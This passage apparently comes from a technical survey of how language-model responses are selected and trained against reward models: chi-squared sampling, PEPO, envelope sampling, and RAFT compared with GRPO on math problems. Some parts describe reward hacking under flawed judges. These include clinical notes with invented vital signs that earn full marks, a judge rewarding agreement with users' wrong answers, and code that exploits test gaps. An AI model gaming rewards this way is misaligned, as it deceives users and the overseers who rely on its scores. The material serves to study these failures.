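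The researchers apply the same analysis to the KL-based target that RSO samples from, and point out that it can miss the optimal guarantee whatever the value of β and can require many more draws. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the χ² sampler needs at most about 11 draws per accepted response, compared with up to 22,000 for the exact KL sampler. The same β does not impose equally strong penalties in the two samplers, so these figures show how the number of draws grows, not how many draws each sampler needs to reach the same quality.

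In the example with flawed responses, the KL-based target has an average true quality of only 0.555 even at the best β, barely above the reference policy's 0.545. The χ² target reaches 0.77 at β = 0.065, close to the 0.063 given by ε/√C, and takes about 23 draws per accepted response. Best-of-16 does equally well, so the χ² target outperforms RSO's KL-based target here but not best-of-16. If β is far too small, the χ² target also concentrates on the flawed response.

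In tests on grade-school math problems, best-of-K's accuracy rose and then fell as the pool grew, while the learned reward of its selected answers kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not fall in this way. The method selects one answer for a user, so RSO would need a version that selects several responses for training.

### Putting good answers back into the prompt

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) use the reward model to change what the language model generates next. Whenever an answer's reward passes a threshold, they add that answer to the prompt before generating the next one. At the end, they return the highest-scoring answer.

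Yu and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of sources with different ways of answering. Suppose one source in twenty gives the best answer 20% of the time and the others never do. Independent draws from the mixture then produce that answer 1% of the time. Including high-scoring answers in the prompt can indicate which source to follow, which raises the chance towards 20%. They prove that when the sources differ, the minimum number of samples needed is lower for a sequential method than for independent draws. Their method also outperformed standard ones across several benchmarks.

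This improves generation efficiency but does not solve the problem of a wrong reward. The theory measures success by the same reward the method uses to filter answers. Yu and colleagues compare the effect of filtering to that of χ² regularisation, but an overrated answer that passes the threshold could make similar answers more likely.

### Sampling where an ensemble agrees

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that looks for agreement between several policies instead of penalising rare responses. PEPO splits the human comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then gives each response a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, after a correction that puts the policies on the same scale.

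Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If we ignore the correction and take the lower probability for each response, we get 50%, 10% and 10%. Scaling these to sum to one gives A about 71% and B and C about 14% each, so a response that is likely under only one policy loses most of its advantage.

To sample from this distribution, PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability under the policy it was drawn from. The acceptance rate is the sum of these lowest probabilities over all responses, here 70%. If the policies overlapped so little that the sum was 0.01%, the sampler would need 10,000 draws on average to accept one response.

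Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's shortfall against any given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas DPO needs coverage of all policies. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, PEPO can be used without knowing which model wrote the responses. The proof treats every prompt and response separately, and its bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. The proof also requires a large ensemble. For one prompt with 20 possible answers and 95% confidence, the formula gives 32 policies, while three worked best in the team's simulation of that size.

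In practice, taking the minimum led to a very high rejection rate, so for the language-model test of rejection sampling, the team used the policies' average probability minus a small multiple of their standard deviation. That version had the best win rate but generated responses the most slowly. For the main experiments, they combined the policies one token at a time, which avoids rejecting whole responses but only approximates the distribution in the theorem.

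With this faster version, PEPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then levelled off, while DPO's rose and then fell. At its best point, Llama-3.1-8B trained with PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for χ²PO, which builds the χ² penalty into training. Using too many policies made the results worse, because each had less data to learn from. The ensemble also can't detect an error that all its members share. If labellers consistently prefer longer answers, policies trained on different parts of the data will probably all favour length.

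### Choosing which responses people label

A developer who can collect a few more labels can correct the reward model before using it to select responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which responses to label. Ordinary samples may contain almost none of the responses that the reward model overrates, in which case labeling those samples does not correct the error.

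Their method, envelope sampling, starts with a policy optimised against the uncorrected reward. The team sets limits on how wrong that reward could be. For each response, they calculate the highest probability it could have if the policy were re-optimised against a reward corrected within those limits. The envelope distribution is proportional to these probabilities. It gives extra weight to responses that are rare under the original optimised policy but could become more likely if the reward were corrected.

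The final policy's shortfall is at most the variance of the remaining reward error, multiplied by a coverage factor and divided by 2β. The envelope has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any labelling distribution if the true and corrected rewards both lie within the limits. The team acknowledges that developers usually can't verify this condition. In a simplified case where overrated responses make up 1% of the original policy's output, ordinary sampling needs on the order of 100 times as many labels to find them all.

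In one experiment, a small language model wrote notes of doctor–patient conversations, and an AI judge scored their completeness. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented measurements. The judge gave the note full marks. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and another model used those labels to revise the judge's instructions.

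| Notes labelled | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The last two rows show results after 128 DPO updates, averaged over three runs. The benefit was clear, but the size of the difference in invented vital signs varied widely between runs.

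Sampling from the envelope can take a very large number of draws. The exact method draws from the optimised policy and accepts each response with a probability that may be as low as exp(−S/β), where S is the largest difference the limits allow between the reward's errors on two responses. In a simulation with only five possible outputs, S = 7 and β = 0.5, the method averaged 240,000 draws per accepted sample.

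The team tried the sampler in 486 simulated settings, with a limit of 200,000 draws in each. It produced the required 512 samples in 252 settings and none in 167. The expected number of draws per accepted sample ranged from 1.02 to 2.5 × 10^45. For the clinical notes, the team chose S so that the sampler accepted about 80% of draws. This kept the number of draws low but also greatly reduced the extra weight on rare responses.

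An alternative is to train a model to produce envelope samples, using a reward that includes a bonus for rare responses. In the simulations, this worked in all 1,458 training runs with natural-gradient updates, which use exact information about the distribution. With the standard optimiser Adam and gradients estimated from samples, it worked in 1,026. Dandapanthula and colleagues have not yet demonstrated the approach on a full language model.

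A simpler option is to label samples from the optimised policy without reweighting them. This was enough for the clinical notes and for a test in which a judge rewarded agreeing with a user's wrong answers. It can fail when the judge overrates several kinds of response to different degrees, because the most overrated kind may leave few samples of the others. It can also fail when the judge underrates good, ordinary responses, because the optimised policy then rarely produces them.

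## Training only on successes compared with using failures

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check whether a response is right, so no reward model is needed. Experiments on such problems can therefore test selection without most of the errors of a learned reward. They can show whether a model learns enough from its successes, which are all that RAFT keeps, or also needs its failures. But nobody compares responses in these experiments, so they don't test learning from human preferences and can't measure label efficiency.

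### RAFT as a policy gradient

Reinforce, which Williams introduced in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, meaning one that follows the gradient of the average reward. The model writes responses, and each update changes a response's log-probability in proportion to its reward. This works because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

∇E[r(x,y)] = E[r(x,y)·∇log π(y|x)].

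If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, incorrect responses contribute nothing to the policy gradient, leaving the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the correct responses. RAFT with these rewards is therefore a policy gradient method that trains only on successes, provided that it keeps every correct response and generates new responses after each update.

With Reinforce, developers can also give failures a reward of −1 instead of 0, which makes them less probable. On average, this doubles the size of the update but doesn't change its direction. Replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with 1 and −1 is the same as doubling every reward and then subtracting 1. The subtraction has no average effect because probabilities sum to one, so ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own responses. Penalizing failures still matters in practice, because a few responses per prompt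 give a noisy estimate of the average update, and because developers usually take several steps on each batch.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, weights each response to a prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows these weights for a group of four responses.

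| Correct responses | RAFT | Reinforce, rewards 1 and −1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | No update | −1 for each | No update |
| 1 of 4 | +1 for the correct one | +1 for the correct one, −1 for the others | +1.73 for the correct one, −0.58 for the others |
| 3 of 4 | +1 for each correct one | +1 for each correct one, −1 for the other | +0.58 for each correct one, −1.73 for the other |
| 4 of 4 | +1 for each | +1 for each | No update |

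The methods also differ in how much each problem counts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that each method maximises a different increasing function of p, the probability of solving a problem. For Reinforce it is p itself. Averaging the gradient over each problem's correct responses gives roughly log p, and GRPO gives roughly the arcsine of √p. The slope of the function determines a problem's weight:

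| Success rate | Reinforce | Average over successes, 4 responses | Average over successes, unlimited responses | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 3.8 | 25 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 96% | 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 5.1 |

The original RAFT keeps one response per prompt. If it picks that response at random from the correct ones, it behaves like the average over successes. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions in general. A model flexible enough to solve every problem would reach the same optimum under all of them, although the training path may differ.

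### The comparison on mathematics problems

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 problems with known answers. Each iteration used 1,024 problems with four responses each. In this experiment, RAFT kept all correct responses. The researchers tuned each method separately, then measured average accuracy on three benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

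| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and within 0.8 points on LLaMA. The results have no error bars, and on Qwen the top three methods are too close to rank.

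Reinforce is the most informative comparison for RAFT++ because it uses the same corrections for reusing a batch but also trains on failures. It scored 2.2 points lower than RAFT++ on Qwen and 3.4 points lower on LLaMA, so adding every failure with a weight of −1 made the results worse. GRPO and Reinforce-Rej, a variant of Reinforce that leaves out some prompts, use failures more selectively and did slightly better than RAFT++.

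### What RAFT++ adds

RAFT++ uses importance weights to correct for changes in the model since it generated the responses. Each token's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was generated.

RAFT++ also clips the ratio. Once a token in a correct response has become more than 20% more probable, it stops contributing to updates on that batch. A token that started at 50% can rise to about 60% before its own updates stop, and one that started at 1% can rise to about 1.2%. The corresponding lower limit has no effect in RAFT++, because every response it trains on has a positive weight.

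Clipping was essential, because the model did worse with importance ratios alone than with plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large ratios, though rare, cause updates big enough to destabilise training.

### Why RAFT++ starts faster and then slows down

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but its progress then slowed noticeably and GRPO overtook it. The first 100 iterations use about 102,000 of the 860,000 problems, so the problems had not run out by then.

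The slowdown coincided with a drop in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. With both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. A low-entropy model keeps writing similar solutions, so it seldom finds a new one to learn from.

A further test supports this explanation. The team raised LLaMA's upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, as in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. This lets unlikely tokens in correct responses gain more probability before clipping stops them. Entropy became more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training, even though it still learned only from successes. Part of GRPO's late advantage may therefore come from preserving variety, which developers can also do in other ways.

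### The ablation: which failures to drop

To find out why GRPO beats Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues changed one component of Reinforce at a time and compared accuracy on the training problems. They ran this experiment only on the LLaMA model.

- Removing problems with no correct response gave most of the improvement.
- Removing problems with only correct responses helped little.
- Removing both kinds gave a slightly higher reward and steadier entropy. This is Reinforce-Rej.
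- Dividing by the standard deviation as well added little.
- Subtracting the group's average reward, without removing any problems, did not raise the reward and moved the model further from its starting point.

On hard problems, all four responses are often wrong. Reinforce then makes each of them less probable but has no correct response to make more probable, so the probability may move to other wrong answers.

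The team concludes that GRPO's main strength is that it drops problems with only wrong responses. The last result in the list doesn't fully support this. Subtracting the average gives every response in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, so that variant ignores these groups too, yet it did not improve. However, it also changes the weights in mixed groups and still counts the ignored responses when averaging over the batch. The ablation shows that all-wrong groups harm plain Reinforce, but it doesn't fully explain GRPO's advantage.

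*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports two of these points. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar results. Excluding groups whose answers were all right or all wrong from the batch average raised the model's projected accuracy with unlimited computing. Those groups already had zero weight, so the gain came from how the loss was averaged. This may also explain why subtracting the mean alone did not help in the smaller study.

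Dropping all-wrong groups discards responses to the hardest problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several alternatives: generating responses to other problems until the batch is full, predicting which problems will be uninformative and skipping them, or constructing a training signal from something other than the reward. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes the last approach, ranking wrong responses by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for correct ones. The mistakes may also be informative. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that training helped substantially more on problems with varied wrong answers than on problems where the model kept making the same mistake.

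### How failures preserve variety

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model only on its correct responses and another only on its incorrect ones. They used 7,500 problems with eight responses each, and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only on successes raised pass@1, but when given more than eight attempts, the model solved fewer problems than before training. Training only on failures improved pass@k for most values of k up to 256 and often matched GRPO. With Qwen3-4B, the model trained only on failures solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. The model trained only on successes did not improve on the original.

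For example, suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A and B always lead to a correct answer and C never does. The table shows how one sampled response changes the tokens' scores, from which the model calculates their probabilities.

| Sampled token | How often | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | 60% | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
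| B (success) | 30% | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| C (failure) | 10% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

Each success with A lowers B more than it lowers C, although B is also correct. A failure with C raises both A and B. If we weight the rows by how often they occur, the two successes together change the scores of A, B and C by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09, the same totals as the failure alone. The average update is therefore the same, as the policy-gradient formula implies, but training on successes reaches it through large changes that partly cancel. With few samples, a run of A's can make B rare, and the model then seldom produces the successes with B that would raise it again.

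Training on failures alone works better in some settings than in others. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that training on successes quickly reduced entropy, while training on failures maintained it. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, however, failure-only training merely matched DAPO's pass@32, and the paper concludes that training needs both successes and failures.

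GRPO slows the loss of variety but does not prevent it. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports one measure of how much a Qwen2.5 model's correct solutions differ. After GRPO training, this measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on grade-school problems and from 0.42 to 0.32 on MATH-500.

### Using failures only to reduce noise

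*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, a method that keeps the average over successes as its objective and brings failures back in to make the estimate less noisy. If K of N responses are correct, the average gradient over those K is an unbiased estimate of

∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + … + (1/N)∇pass@N.

As the number of responses grows, this sum approaches the gradient of log p. More responses therefore improve the objective itself by giving more weight to problems the model rarely solves. In Reinforce, more responses only reduce noise.

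MaxRL then subtracts the average gradient over all N responses. With one success among 16 responses, the success has a weight of 15/16 and each failure has a weight of −1/16. Like Reinforce-Rej, MaxRL skips problems with no correct response; skipping them worked better in practice.

The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 problems, with 16 responses to each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. It also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to filter answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same result. GRPO gives extra weight to problems that the model already solves almost every time, and the team suspects that this contributes to its loss of variety. How a method weights easy and hard problems may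 therefore matter as much for variety as whether it uses failures.

### Where success-only training falls further behind

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger gap between success-only training and GRPO than the one between RAFT++ and GRPO. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer counting problems and committed to his main hypotheses before training. The success-only method sampled 192 responses per problem from the base model, in a single round, and fine-tuned on the correct ones. On two sets of 100 problems, where both methods used 19,200 responses, GRPO scored 8.4 and 9.2 points higher. The table shows results for a third set, the 73 problems that the base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

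| Method | Times the training samples came from a new model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 1 | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning on successes, three rounds | 3 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 77.8% |

Three rounds closed about 30% of the gap. The rest could come from GRPO's use of failures, its far more frequent resampling, or its higher learning rate. The result doesn't contradict the Numina-Math comparison, where RAFT generated new responses in every iteration and had thousands of times as many problems.

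The fine-tuning data also contained few hard problems. In the mixed-difficulty set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses came from the hardest third, while most of GRPO's improvement on that set came from hard test problems. Chaudhry suggests that limiting responses per problem might narrow the gap. The original RAFT has such a limit.

Code verification is a less favourable case for RAFT, even with fresh samples. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five without running them. With the same number of updates, GRPO models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters reached average accuracies of 44%, 65% and 81%. RAFT models scored about 12.6 points lower at each size, and the smallest did no better than guessing.

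Lucky guesses may partly explain this. A random choice is right 32% of the time in this task, so RAFT can easily train on faulty reasoning that led to the right choice. Faulty reasoning is much less likely to reach the right answer to an open-ended mathematics problem, but the quality of the reasoning still matters there. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) improved RAFT++ by filtering its correct responses with a model that scores individual reasoning steps. The filtered version also beat ordinary RAFT++ when the latter was given twice as many responses.

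RAFT's training reward rose steadily for the smallest verifier but levelled off, and sometimes fell, for the larger ones. Other versions of RAFT showed the same instability. But RAFT was much cheaper than GRPO, at $12.91 per training step for the largest model compared with $36.99. When the wrong programs passed at least 70% of their tests, the largest RAFT model was only 1.6 points behind GRPO.

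No published comparison shows which method is best at the scale of leading models. Khatri and colleagues found that methods with an early lead can fall behind as training continues. RAFT++ also lost an early lead. The established recipes they compared at large budgets all learn from failures, so their study does not show where the performance of a success-only method would level off.

### What carries over to preference rewards

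Dropping groups with only wrong responses was the most useful change in the Reinforce ablation, but it has no direct counterpart with a preference reward model. Such a model scores responses without marking any as wrong, so RAFT always finds a best response, even when all of them are poor. GRPO can also reinforce a poor response. If four bad responses score −4, −3, −3 and −2, the last one gets a weight of +1.41. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this can happen whenever rewards are graded rather than simply right or wrong. A minimum score would exclude such groups, but like ReST's threshold, it has the weakness that scores may not be comparable between prompts.

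The case for using failures may be stronger when a failure is more reliable evidence than a pass. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) therefore train only on proven failures and treat responses that pass as unlabelled. They make each update smaller when fewer responses in the group have passed. Their method achieved higher pass@k than the alternatives on code, logic and mathematics when no complete check was available. RAFT would train on every response that passed, including those that exploited gaps in the tests.

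GRPO's advantage on mathematics may not extend to preference data either. Sun and colleagues tested their gradual acceptance weight on HH dialogues with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Averaged over three runs, their method earned a higher reward than both PPO and GRPO. Its final KL divergence from the reference policy was 16% lower than PPO's and 53% lower than GRPO's, so GRPO's divergence was about 1.8 times PPO's.
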